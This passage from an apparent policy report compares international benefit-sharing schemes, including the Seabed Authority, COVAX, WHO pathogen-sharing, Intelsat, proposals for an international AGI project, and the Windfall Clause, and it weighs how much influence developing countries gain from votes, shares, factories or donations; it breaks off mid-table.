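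IFAD shows that donors will share control over a fund with its recipients, even when they put in little. But initial pledges were only about $1 billion, and the votes were about how to spend money the donors had already agreed to give. The votes gave recipient governments no influence over American interest rates or European tariffs.

### Revenue, technology and votes on the seabed

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with potato-sized nodules that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In Article 29 of the Charter, UN members called the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind and left the arrangements for sharing its benefits to a treaty. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority for this purpose. All members vote in its Assembly, and a Council of 36 members makes most of the practical decisions.

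Under the 1982 text, a company that wanted to mine would have gone through roughly these steps:

1. With a member state as its sponsor, it proposes an area large enough for two mines. The Authority keeps half for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority itself would own.
2. It pays the Authority fees and a share of its production or proceeds, which the Authority distributes with particular regard to developing countries.
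3. If the Enterprise can't buy the technology it needs on the open market, the company has to supply it on fair commercial terms.

Member states would also have lent the Enterprise money for its first mine. The Council would have decided by a two-thirds majority, a three-quarters majority or consensus, depending on the subject. After some years of mining, a conference could have revised the whole system, and its amendments would have bound all members once three-quarters of the members had ratified them.

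The United States voted against the convention in April 1982, along with Israel, Turkey and Venezuela, while 130 countries voted for it. President Reagan's government objected to the compulsory transfer of technology, the limits on production, its small influence in the Council, and the possibility that amendments it had rejected would bind it. Sharing revenue alone might have been negotiable, but the government would not accept other countries deciding how much it had to share.

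Other industrial countries also held back, so almost all of the first sixty countries to ratify were developing ones. They would have to run the Authority with no mining technology and very little money. In 1994, before the convention came into force, they accepted a separate agreement that removed compulsory technology transfer, the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise from the mining rules. Developing countries would have to obtain technology on the open market or through joint ventures, though the Authority could ask companies and their governments to cooperate.

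The agreement also divided the Council into chambers. Large consumers of the metals, large investors in seabed mining and large exporters of the metals each have a chamber of four members, and developing countries elected under two other categories form another chamber. If the Council can't reach consensus, a decision of substance needs two-thirds of the votes and fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. Three consumer countries can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members want, whereas it would take 13 countries to block it without the chambers.

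Developing countries have a blocking chamber too, but they need many more members to use it. They are also badly placed to stop a mine, because the Council has to approve any application that the Authority's technical commission recommends unless two-thirds of the members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. Two of the four investor countries could save an application by not voting to reject it.

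Developing countries gave up a great deal in 1994, but in return Germany, Japan, Britain and most other industrial countries joined the convention, so the Authority now regulates their companies. Mining firms still have to offer it reserved areas. The agreement also guaranteed the United States a seat in the consumers' chamber. The American government signed the agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention.

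### Licences from Washington

The United States had its own law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, under which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) can license American companies to mine in international waters. The US government regards such mining as a freedom of the high seas, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). China and the head of the Seabed Authority rejected that view in April 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to speed up these licences.

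The first company to take advantage was The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had been exploring under the Authority's rules with Nauru and Tonga as its sponsors. With the Authority's rules for commercial mining still unfinished, the company applied for a U.S. permit that same month through its American subsidiary. In January 2026 NOAA allowed companies to apply for exploration and commercial mining together. This should shorten the process, according to The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes NOAA Rule Modernizing Deep-Seabed Mining Permits for U.S. Companies* (2026).

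The company's new application covers about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, an area the size of Sri Lanka. The original covered about 25,000, according to Marine Technology News' *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026). Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* reports that NOAA later found the new application met all the legal requirements. In May, NOAA certified a separate application to explore a further 122,000 square kilometres. Certification only allows NOAA to begin an environmental review and is not a licence.

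In June a second company, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., said it had passed an early stage of the same process (Schuler 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application from The Metals Company. One of them, the Center for Biological Diversity, says in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) that the agency published none of the relevant studies for the public to review.

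That lawsuit is about a right to information under American law. The American process gives other countries no vote and sends nothing to the Seabed Authority for them to share. A country such as Nauru, which hoped to earn money as a sponsor, now depends on the company still finding its sponsorship useful. An AI developer, which could move more easily than a mine, might also respond to an international sharing scheme it disliked by looking for a government willing to license it on easier terms.

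Most governments still recognise the Authority, and some buyers, insurers and banks may avoid metal mined without its approval. That could make an American permit less valuable than it looks. On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected NOAA to decide on its licence and commercial permit by mid-December, Marine Technology News reported in *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

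## COVAX: donated vaccines and the demand to make them

COVAX was an international scheme that bought Covid-19 vaccines for rich and poor countries together. Four organisations ran it from April 2020 until the end of 2023: the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN children's agency UNICEF, the vaccine research fund CEPI, and Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries. Developing countries took the doses COVAX offered, but many of them also wanted the right and the know-how to make vaccines themselves, which is different from receiving donations or having a vote in decisions.

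### One pool for rich and poor

When COVAX began, nobody knew which vaccines would work. COVAX planned to sign contracts with several manufacturers before their trials finished, so that its members would get doses whichever vaccine succeeded. It also hoped to lower the price by buying for many countries at once.

Richer members, known as self-financing countries, would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries. Both groups would receive vaccines at the same rate, in proportion to population, until each country had enough for 20 per cent of its people. COVAX expected this to take 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

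The founders wanted to start quickly, so they did not create a new institution. Gorodensky, Grundy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX* that each of the four organisations answered to its own board. Gavi's board had final responsibility for the purchases. Developing countries' governments hold five of its 28 seats, the same number as donor governments.

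The countries in the scheme had two councils, both of which could only advise. Gavi's *COVAX Facility governance explained* describes the role of the council for the 90 or more self-financing countries as offering "guidance and advice". The other council was for the subsidised countries, but donors could join it too. Gavi's *What was the COVAX Facility?* lists ministers from Canada, Indonesia and Ethiopia as its chairs.

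Staff from Gavi and WHO used an algorithm to propose how many doses each country should get, and 12 independent experts checked the proposals. A journalist told Gorodensky and colleagues that the algorithm was "top secret", which made it hard for a government to find out why its doses had gone elsewhere. Pharmaceutical companies had representatives on the committee that recommended which vaccines to invest in.

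On paper, then, the paying countries had little more say than the subsidised ones. But COVAX also let them sign their own contracts with manufacturers, and this mattered much more than a seat on a council, because a rich country that didn't want to wait for its COVAX doses could buy vaccines directly.

### Why the doses came late

Rich governments started buying before COVAX had much money. By August 2020, the United States had contracts for about 800 million doses of several vaccines. COVAX had raised only $2 billion for vaccines by November, and Gavi (2023) admitted in its closing statement that a lack of cash had limited its ability to sign early contracts. Everyone interviewed for *Public Health and Political Corporate Social Responsibility* named the rich countries' separate deals as the main obstacle. One interviewee said that some countries had secured enough doses to vaccinate their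 people three times over.

Rich countries also paid more. Gorodensky and colleagues cite an estimate that an mRNA vaccine, which carries genetic instructions for part of the virus, cost about $1.18 a dose to make in 2021. COVAX reportedly paid nearly five times the production cost, while governments buying for themselves paid between four and 24 times that cost.

COVAX then lost its largest supplier. It had expected the Serum Institute of India to make most of its AstraZeneca vaccine, but in the spring of 2021 India had a severe second wave of infections, and its government held back exports. Shipments to COVAX resumed only in November.

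COVAX could not find enough vaccine to buy, so it asked rich countries for their spare doses. In *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity*, de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng (2022) compared what governments promised with what they delivered. By the end of 2021, the United States had delivered 43 per cent of its pledge, France 37 per cent, Canada 31 per cent and Britain 22 per cent. Only Belgium, Denmark and Sweden had delivered everything they pledged. This was a simple form of the commitment problem, since donors had little reason to deliver quickly when a new variant might make them want the doses for themselves.

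More than half of that year's donations to COVAX arrived in the last six weeks of the year. According to WHO's director-general, two-thirds of donated doses were less than three months from expiring. A health ministry that gets a few weeks' notice of a large delivery has to find refrigerators, staff and the right syringes quickly, and gets the blame if doses go to waste.

COVAX had asked donors not to choose who received their doses, but many apparently did. The Lancet reported that donors had earmarked 75 per cent of the donations COVAX had received by October 2021. De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng couldn't confirm the figure, because COVAX published nothing on earmarking and didn't answer their questions. But they found that all 8.1 million doses Spain gave through COVAX up to mid-November went to Latin America.

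Manufacturers caused delays too. Some of their contracts with rich governments forbade the use of doses abroad, and the two sides took months to renegotiate them. Companies also failed to deliver what COVAX itself had ordered. The European Union sued AstraZeneca for late deliveries, but COVAX doesn't seem to have sued any company, probably because it couldn't risk a dispute with suppliers it still needed.

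In 2021 COVAX delivered 910 million doses, less than half its target and about a tenth of all doses given worldwide that year. At the end of the year, 8.5 per cent of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with more than three-quarters in high-income and upper-middle-income countries. *The devil's in the detail* reports that COVAX had delivered 1.72 billion doses by mid-September 2022, and *Corruption risks in COVID-19 vaccine deployment* gives a total of about 1.99 billion by the time it closed in December 2023. COVAX therefore delivered almost all the doses it had planned for 2021, but took two more years to do so.

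### The case for COVAX

Gavi estimates that COVAX prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in the subsidised countries. COVAX supplied 74 per cent of the doses that low-income countries received, and 52 of the 92 subsidised countries got more than half of their vaccines from it. World Economic Forum (2024) calls it the largest source of vaccines for many African countries, which had little capacity to make their own.

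COVAX was also fast by past standards. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, most countries got no vaccine. Gavi says COVAX doses first reached people in a lower-income country in January 2021, 39 days after the first vaccination in a rich country. That is hard to reconcile with COVAX's first shipment abroad, which arrived in Ghana on 24 February, but even the later date is within three months of the first vaccination in a rich country. COVAX had shipped doses to 100 countries six weeks after it began deliveries.

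The estimate of deaths comes from a model, and Gavi has an interest in a high number. The estimate also compares COVAX with having fewer vaccines, whereas the critics compare it with a fairer distribution of the vaccines that existed. *The devil's in the detail* cites the Center for Global Development's view that shortages and unequal distribution in 2021 probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, which could be true even if the estimate is right.

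Gavi also reports that 57 per cent of people in the 92 subsidised countries had two doses by the end, compared with 67 per cent worldwide. This favourable figure needs more care because those countries include India, which has more than a third of their combined population and vaccinated its people mostly with doses made at home.

Defenders of COVAX can fairly say that nobody had a working alternative on the same scale. The African Union's own purchasing trust ordered 220 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, but these too began to arrive only in August 2021. Nunes (2025), in *I Think From the Beginning the Ambitions Were Compromised*, reports that COVAX favoured the poorest countries, but not by enough to offset the inequality between countries.

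The best practical criticism of COVAX is that its money came too late. In July 2023, *Gavi commits USD 1.65 billion for COVID vaccines* (Usher, 2023) reported that COVAX had $2.7 billion left and that demand was "close to zero". If COVAX had held that money in the summer of 2020, it could have ordered vaccines when the rich countries did.

### Permission to copy a vaccine

In October 2020, two months before Britain began mass vaccination, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend parts of its agreement on intellectual property, which requires members to protect patents and trade secrets. A government could already issue a compulsory licence, which lets a company make a patented product without the patent owner's consent, but only within that government's country and mainly for that country's market. The proposed waiver would have lifted those limits worldwide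 for Covid vaccines, tests and treatments, and would also have covered trade secrets.

More than 100 countries eventually supported the waiver. But the WTO normally decides by consensus, so the European Union, Britain and Switzerland could hold it up. The United States switched to supporting a waiver in May 2021, but only for vaccines. COVAX took no side, saying intellectual property was outside its work. Tamaryn Nelson of Amnesty International, quoted by Gorodensky and colleagues, thought COVAX was "shooting itself in the foot" by ignoring a way to increase supply.

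On 17 June 2022 the WTO's members agreed to a much narrower measure. For five years, developing countries may authorise companies to make patented Covid vaccines without the patent owners' consent and to export any number of them to other developing countries. The decision leaves out tests and treatments, and in 2024 members failed to agree on adding them. The decision also came too late to matter much, since by May 2022 WHO was reporting that vaccine supply exceeded demand.

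It's unclear how many more doses the original waiver would have produced. Moderna, one of the two main makers of mRNA vaccines, promised in October 2020 not to enforce its Covid patents during the pandemic, yet a year later no other company was selling a copy of its vaccine. A patent describes an invention, but a factory also needs the recipe, the equipment and people who have done the work before. Even a waiver that stops a company from suing over its trade secrets can't make it teach them to anyone. Supporters of the waiver could reply that few investors will build a factory based on one company's temporary promise, and that a clear rule in 2020 would have given other manufacturers time to learn how to make the vaccines.

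### What a factory gives a country

The Serum Institute made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence in the Indian city of Pune, so the Indian government could keep the doses when Indians needed them, even though it had no vote at AstraZeneca. African governments waiting for the same doses had a place on an advisory group but no way to obtain the doses. India had asked for the waiver on behalf of the developing world, and its export restrictions then gave African countries a good reason to want factories in Africa.

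Although a factory doesn't give a country a say over what companies abroad develop, charge or export, as a vote might, a donor can't withdraw it, and it will still be there in the next pandemic. Workers who have learned to make one mRNA vaccine can also use much of that knowledge to make another.

The kind of control over vaccine production matters, though. In 2021 the South African company Aspen was filling vials with Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and Johnson & Johnson sent millions of those doses to Europe while most South Africans were still unvaccinated. The South African government had given up the right to restrict exports in its contract with Johnson & Johnson. In 2022 Aspen obtained a licence to sell the vaccine under its own name, but by then other vaccines were plentiful and it received no orders.

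In June 2021, WHO announced a technology hub in Cape Town, where a small company called Afrigen would learn to make mRNA vaccines and teach manufacturers in other developing countries. Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech declined to help, so Afrigen's scientists worked from public information about Moderna's vaccine. By early 2022, they had made a version of it in the laboratory.

The hub has since passed its methods to partners in about 15 countries, which suggests that the knowledge can spread without the original companies. But the market for Covid vaccines collapsed before the hub had a product to sell, so a country that relied on it in 2021 would have gone without vaccines for the whole pandemic. The hub's partners turned to other diseases, including tuberculosis and bird flu. At the end of 2025 their vaccines were still in laboratories or early trials, years away from approval.

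Gavi used part of COVAX's leftover money to help with the shortage of customers. Its African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator, which opened in June 2024, can pay African manufacturers up to $1.2 billion over ten years. A company receives a bonus when WHO approves its vaccine, and more for each dose it sells through UN tenders. These payments reward vaccines that people will use, but companies must raise the money to build their plants themselves. Few African companies were close to qualifying by 2025. Africa makes about 1 per cent of the vaccines it uses, and the African Union wants to reach 60 per cent by 2040.

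These factories would depend less on gifts than COVAX's recipients did, but their sales would still depend partly on Gavi's donors, because Gavi pays for most of the vaccines that the poorest African countries use. In June 2025 the American health secretary said that his government would stop contributing to Gavi.

### Indonesia withholds its viruses

Indonesia had already shown another way to get vaccines, by withholding virus samples that vaccine makers needed. Flu viruses change constantly, so for decades countries had sent samples to a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates. The laboratories picked out the dangerous strains and gave them to companies for free. In the mid-2000s, a bird flu called H5N1 was killing more people in Indonesia than anywhere else. The government then learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian sample to develop a vaccine, which Indonesia would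 probably not be able to afford.

Early in 2007 Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending virus samples. She argued that a country has rights over the viruses found on its territory. Many scientists were appalled, with good reason. Without fresh samples, nobody could tell whether the virus was starting to spread easily between people, and Indonesians would have been among the first to die if it did.

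WHO's members opened negotiations that May and adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. It works roughly like this:

1. Countries share samples of potentially pandemic flu viruses with WHO's network.
2. A company that wants the samples signs a contract with WHO.
3. A vaccine manufacturer picks at least two commitments from a list. It may, for example, donate a tenth of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the line, or reserve a tenth at an affordable price.
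4. Companies that use the network also pay half of its running costs, about $28 million a year in total.

The 2009 pandemic helped Indonesia achieve this. It came in the middle of the talks, and rich countries bought up most of the vaccine, which proved Supari's point. But the talks probably wouldn't have begun without her refusal. Other countries needed her cooperation because they couldn't get Indonesian strains anywhere else. Under the framework, companies also have to make their promises before an emergency, when they still need something in return.

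Nobody yet knows whether the companies will keep those promises, because there has been no flu pandemic since. The framework didn't apply to Covid, because it covers only influenza. The bargaining power behind it may also be shrinking, because it depends on countries being able to withhold virus samples. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on the internet, where no country could take it back, and Moderna designed its vaccine from the sequence without a sample.

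### The Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

In May 2025 WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement that would extend this kind of exchange to other pathogens. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their vaccines, tests and treatments in a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. The article puts access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits on an "equal footing". But members left the details to an annex, which they must finish before any country can sign the agreement.

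Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* describes the main dispute. Developing countries want every user of the pathogen-sharing system to register and sign a standard contract with WHO. Rich countries have resisted compulsory contracts and want samples and sequences to move quickly, and some versions of their position would let users stay anonymous. The two sides also disagree about licences to produce vaccines elsewhere and about payments linked to companies' revenue.

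Speed is a serious argument for anonymous access. A researcher who has to register and wait for a lawyer during an outbreak may lose days, and many researchers will never sell anything. But if users are anonymous, WHO can't know which company used a sequence, so it can't ask that company for vaccines. The negotiators could require contracts only from companies above a certain size, but they would still need a way to identify those companies.

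At the talks in September 2026, African, Asian, Caribbean and Middle Eastern groups all asked for legal certainty, and most of them specifically asked for binding contracts. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the European Union's chief negotiator dismissed this as a "transactional approach". Indonesia replied for a group of developing countries: "There is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to." The African countries want to go further and keep pathogen data under regional control until a company has signed a contract. This would restore some of the power Indonesia had in 2007.

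The negotiators are also discussing who will sit on an advisory group for the system and to whom it will report, according to an account from an advocacy group close to developing countries (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). The advisory group would give developing countries some voice in running the exchange, but they have put most of their effort into the contracts, perhaps because they remember how little COVAX's advisory groups could do.

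A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports "significant progress" and three more rounds, in January, February and March 2027, before a new deadline in May. Developing countries can hold out because rich countries want the pathogens, but waiting is risky for them too, because no manufacturer would owe them anything under the agreement if a pandemic began now.

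### A buying pool for computing power

At a UN forum in June 2025, Fabro Steibel of the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio proposed a "Gavi for AI", in which countries would buy compute together. According to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), he suggested that one group manage the money, another decide what to buy and a third distribute the compute. He said that Brazil has 0.2 per cent of the world's computing power.

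Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI answered that the problem wasn't just unequal access, because "everyone needs more". A similar shortage defeated COVAX. Gavi normally buys vaccines that several companies already make and want to sell. If chips are scarce, a pool of poorer countries will have to bid against the richest companies in the world, and will need money in hand before the shortage begins. Even then, the governments of chip-making countries could hold back exports, as India did with vaccines.

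A purchasing pool can also offer sellers only money, and rich buyers have more of it. Indonesia did better because it had something others could not buy elsewhere. Wiaterek and Snoeij want researchers to map where developing countries have this kind of bargaining power in AI. As with gene sequences, a country cannot withhold training data from a company that already has a copy, so data would probably give it less bargaining power than minerals would.

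## Intelsat and proposals that attach votes to investment in AI

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, let countries become part-owners, whereas members of a buying pool are customers with no vote on what the seller makes next. Intelsat began in 1964 under American leadership and owned the satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents. Its members paid part of the cost, received part of the revenue and had votes in proportion to their shares. Two recent proposals would attach votes to investment in AI in a similar way.

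### The interim terms

The United States could have built a satellite system by itself, but William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that it wanted partners for political reasons. It hoped to win goodwill in developing countries during the Cold War, and it wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private system that would mainly have linked rich countries.

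The Americans nevertheless kept developing countries out of the first negotiations, because they expected those countries to ask for one vote each. The United States negotiated with the Europeans, Canada, Japan and Australia, and they agreed to base votes on estimates of international telephone traffic. Americans made the most calls. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) lists 19 founding members and gives the United States 61 per cent of the votes, Britain 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany 6.1 per cent each.

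Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, so the United States, with 61 per cent of the votes, could make them alone. Fourteen matters that were more important, including budgets, prices and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's share, a total of 73.5 per cent. The other members had only 39 per cent between them, so they could not decide these matters without the United States.

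The United States also needed support from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent of the vote, so even with all three behind it, an American proposal needed at least one European supporter. But if members hadn't agreed after 60 days, the required margin fell to 8.5 points for some decisions, such as launches and large contracts. The United States and those three countries could then approve these even if all of Europe objected.

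Later members could together hold no more than 17 per cent of the votes, which guaranteed the United States at least 50.6 per cent. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system. The Europeans accepted these terms in exchange for a promise to renegotiate them within a few years.

### The permanent terms

The renegotiated treaty came into force on 12 February 1973. Its text, in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), bases each member's share of the investment on its actual use of the satellites. A member that made little use of them could hold a share as small as 0.05 per cent.

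Governments had one vote each in Intelsat's Assembly of Parties, which decided on amendments to the treaty but could only make recommendations on most other matters. The organisations that had invested, usually national telephone companies or ministries, met separately and set general rules on prices and on who could use how much capacity. The treaty gives each of these organisations one vote at their meetings, although Forethought describes their votes as weighted by use.

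A Board of Governors made most of Intelsat's practical decisions, and the governors had unequal votes. About twenty governors represented large investors, or groups of smaller ones that had combined their shares. Up to five more could represent regional groups of at least five Intelsat members, however little those members had invested.

No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and any excess went to the other governors in equal parts. If the United States had held 50 per cent on a board of 25, the other 24 governors would each have gained about 0.4 of a percentage point. The combined vote of a regional group of five countries with the smallest possible shares would have risen from 0.25 to 0.67 per cent without any further investment.

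The treaty also weakened the American veto. Important decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, so a member with 40 per cent could block them alone. But a proposal could also pass if all but three governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes. The United States therefore needed at least three other governors on its side to block a proposal.

As other countries' traffic grew, the American share kept falling, and by the 1990s it was about a fifth.

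### What developing countries gained

Developing countries benefited considerably from Intelsat's service. By 1969 its satellites covered every inhabited continent. The permanent treaty required Intelsat to charge all users the same price for the same type of use, so a country with few calls paid no more per circuit than a country on a busy Atlantic route. The American government had also insisted on satellites that stay above one point on the Earth. These worked with cheaper ground stations than AT&T's design required, though countries still had to pay for the stations.

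Goodwill was one reason for serving them. The United States also needed radio frequencies for its satellites, and the international body that allocated frequencies gave every country one vote.

Developing countries gained less influence. Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and many others soon joined, and the regional seats let some of them speak and vote on the Board even though their investments alone were too small to earn them a seat. But they could rarely decide anything without the larger investors.

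Poorer members couldn't make the rich countries stay in Intelsat. From the 1970s it faced competition from domestic satellites, then regional ones, and later undersea fibre-optic cables. It had to cut prices for rich customers, and the equal-price rule extended those cuts to poor countries, where Forethought thinks prices would otherwise have been much higher. Rich countries now had alternatives, and after the Cold War the United States had less interest in using satellites to win goodwill. In 2001 the members turned Intelsat into a private company, so governments no longer ran the satellites. A small intergovernmental body remained to supervise the company's promises to serve poorer countries.

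### An Intelsat for AI

MacAskill and Hadshar suggest Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental tasks. Their 2025 paper leaves open who would join and how members would divide the votes and profits. MacAskill filled in these details in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he describes as a work in progress and expects to be wrong on many specifics.

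He proposes nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to making advanced chips. He leaves out Taiwan, which makes many of those chips, to make China more likely to join later as an ordinary member.

The United States would have 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Later members and private investors could buy another 23 per cent. The last 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, half of it in equal parts and half according to population. Shareholders would receive profits and votes in proportion to their shares, except that companies and individuals would get no votes.

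Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, as it could in 1964. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include which company builds the AI, what values it should follow, when to deploy it, whether to publish its trained parameters, and changes to the treaty.

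Countries outside the founding group would have very little power over those decisions. The founders together would have 67 per cent, just enough for a two-thirds majority, so they would never need anyone else's vote. The United States might not need the other founders' votes either. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their non-voting shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent. Only the rule about six founders would then restrain it, and MacAskill's draft treaty omits that rule.

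He relies on physical safeguards as well as votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the project's data centres down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six of them would have to cooperate to use it. Only founders would have these powers, which would protect New Zealand much better than a vote of one or two per cent because the Americans couldn't simply ignore them.

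Non-members would be in good standing if they trained no model above a set size without the project's permission and did not attack its members. In return, they would get cheap but restricted use of the project's models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate non-members' sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. The project's members would decide who was in good standing by a two-thirds vote, so non-members could lose these benefits without having a vote.

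The shares reserved for countries in good standing would do little to change this. If every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9 per cent and Togo about 0.03 per cent. A seat on the project's board requires more than 1 per cent of the investment, so even India would have to buy additional shares to get one. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and 1 per cent of that is $10 billion. His proposal has no equivalent of Intelsat's regional seats, and he admits that his founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

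As in 1964, members would agree to renegotiate the terms later, within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But in the 1960s everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which gave the Europeans good reason to wait. If AGI greatly increased the lead of the country with the most control over it, the others would be renegotiating from a weaker position. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that the United States might be less willing to give up later influence in that case.

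### Shares in private companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a less ambitious proposal in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would build AGI, and people, funds and governments everywhere could buy shares in them. The companies would operate under the laws of a host country, probably the United States. The host would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom thinks existing protections for property may be more reliable than a new institution designed for AGI, and that foreign investors would have less reason to resent the project or race against it.

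Owning part of such a company would not necessarily give a country much say in running it. Bostrom imagines three classes of shares with equal rights to profit but with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone might buy the first class, while the others might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept certain AI rules, or for founders.

Suppose a company issues 900 shares of the first class, 90 of the second and 10 of the third. The classes carry 900, 900 and 10,000 votes respectively, or 11,800 in total. The first class receives 90 per cent of the profits but has under 8 per cent of the votes. A country with ten shares of the first class would receive 1 per cent of the profits and have less than 0.1 per cent of the votes.

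The host government doesn't need shares to ban a product or stop the company from training a more advanced model. If Indonesia owned a fifth of an American AI company and the American government owned none, the American government could still halt a release that Indonesia wanted. Indonesia would have to persuade enough other shareholders before it could halt a release that the American government allowed.

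Bostrom lists other ways for foreign governments to influence the company. They can regulate what it sells within their borders, which works best for countries with large markets, or bargain through diplomacy or treaties. As a last resort, countries that host its data centres can seize them.

### What one per cent of the votes is worth

Consider an organisation with 100 votes. The largest member has 52, and 48 other countries, including ours, have one each.

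- **Simple majority:** The largest member passes whatever it likes. Our country can't stop it even with the support of all 47 others.
- **An 85 per cent rule, as in the IMF:** The largest member now needs 33 of the others to pass anything. Our country can block a proposal if it finds 15 partners, because 16 votes against leave only 84 in favour. But the largest member can still block anything alone.
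- **A chamber that can block, as at the Seabed Authority:** Our country belongs to a chamber of ten, and any six of them can stop a decision. It now needs only five partners, even if the other 94 votes are all in favour.

The largest member can offer one of the six a private deal even in the chamber. Under all of these rules, our country needs the largest member's agreement to get anything done, except when that member is absent and the matter is an ordinary decision that needs only a simple majority.

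### Votes that follow wealth

One objection to all these arrangements is that they give richer countries more votes, so countries that are poor now would have the least say over a technology that may determine whether they stay poor.

Bostrom accepts that people in low-income countries would have very little influence under his proposal, but compares it with the alternative of an AGI project owned by the American government. He uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. He puts worldwide share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans would score about 0.96, since it would leave out 96 per cent of humanity.

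The comparison is reasonable for profits but less convincing for influence. If a few founders hold shares with 1,000 votes each, control is much more concentrated than ownership. Both figures are also close to the maximum, so either arrangement would be very unequal. Bostrom adds that charities and governments could buy shares for people who can't afford them, but someone would still have to provide the money. He is probably right that the most powerful countries would refuse a project run by the United Nations with equal votes.

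A second reply is that a small binding share is worth more than a large promise. In money terms, this is true only if the company is unlikely enough to keep the promise. For example, shares that reliably pay $1 million a year are worth more than a promise of $10 million a year if the chance that the company keeps the promise is less than one in ten. Shares also have the advantage that a country can sell them if it loses confidence in the company.

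Shareholders in an American company also depend on American courts and Congress to enforce their rights, and foreign property is not always safe from governments. In 2022 Western countries froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in response to its invasion of Ukraine. Most investors need not expect the same treatment, but a government might be tempted to take control of a company that was about to build AGI.

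A small share gives its holders influence mainly if they can combine to block decisions. A small change to MacAskill's proposal could give them that power. If the other founders had 13 per cent instead of 15, and the reserved shares made up 12 per cent and carried votes, the United States would keep its majority for ordinary decisions. But the founders together would have only 65 per cent, so they would need outside support for every major decision. They might get it from a rich country that had bought shares, but poorer countries would at least have votes that the founders might need.

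## The Windfall Clause: a promise to give away extreme profits

An AI company that adopted the Windfall Clause would promise to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous. It would make this promise before anyone knew which company would succeed. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set out the idea in *The Windfall Clause*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford. The recipients would pay nothing, whereas under MacAskill's and Bostrom's proposals most countries would have to buy most of their shares in AI.

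The clause's proponents worried that AI might come to do most paid work while the shareholders of a few companies received most of the income. Donations could support people who had lost their jobs. Poor countries might need the money most, because automation could end the advantage in cheap labour that has helped other countries industrialise. *Democratising AI* (2023) places the clause between charity and taxation, because companies can choose whether to sign but must pay once they have.

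### What a company would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues count a company's yearly profit as a windfall if it is at least about 1 per cent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They sketch one possible formula for the clause, with brackets like those of an income tax. The table applies this formula to a company that makes $3 trillion before tax in a world economy of $120 trillion.

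| Profit as a share of world output | In a $120 trillion economy | Share donated | Owed on $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
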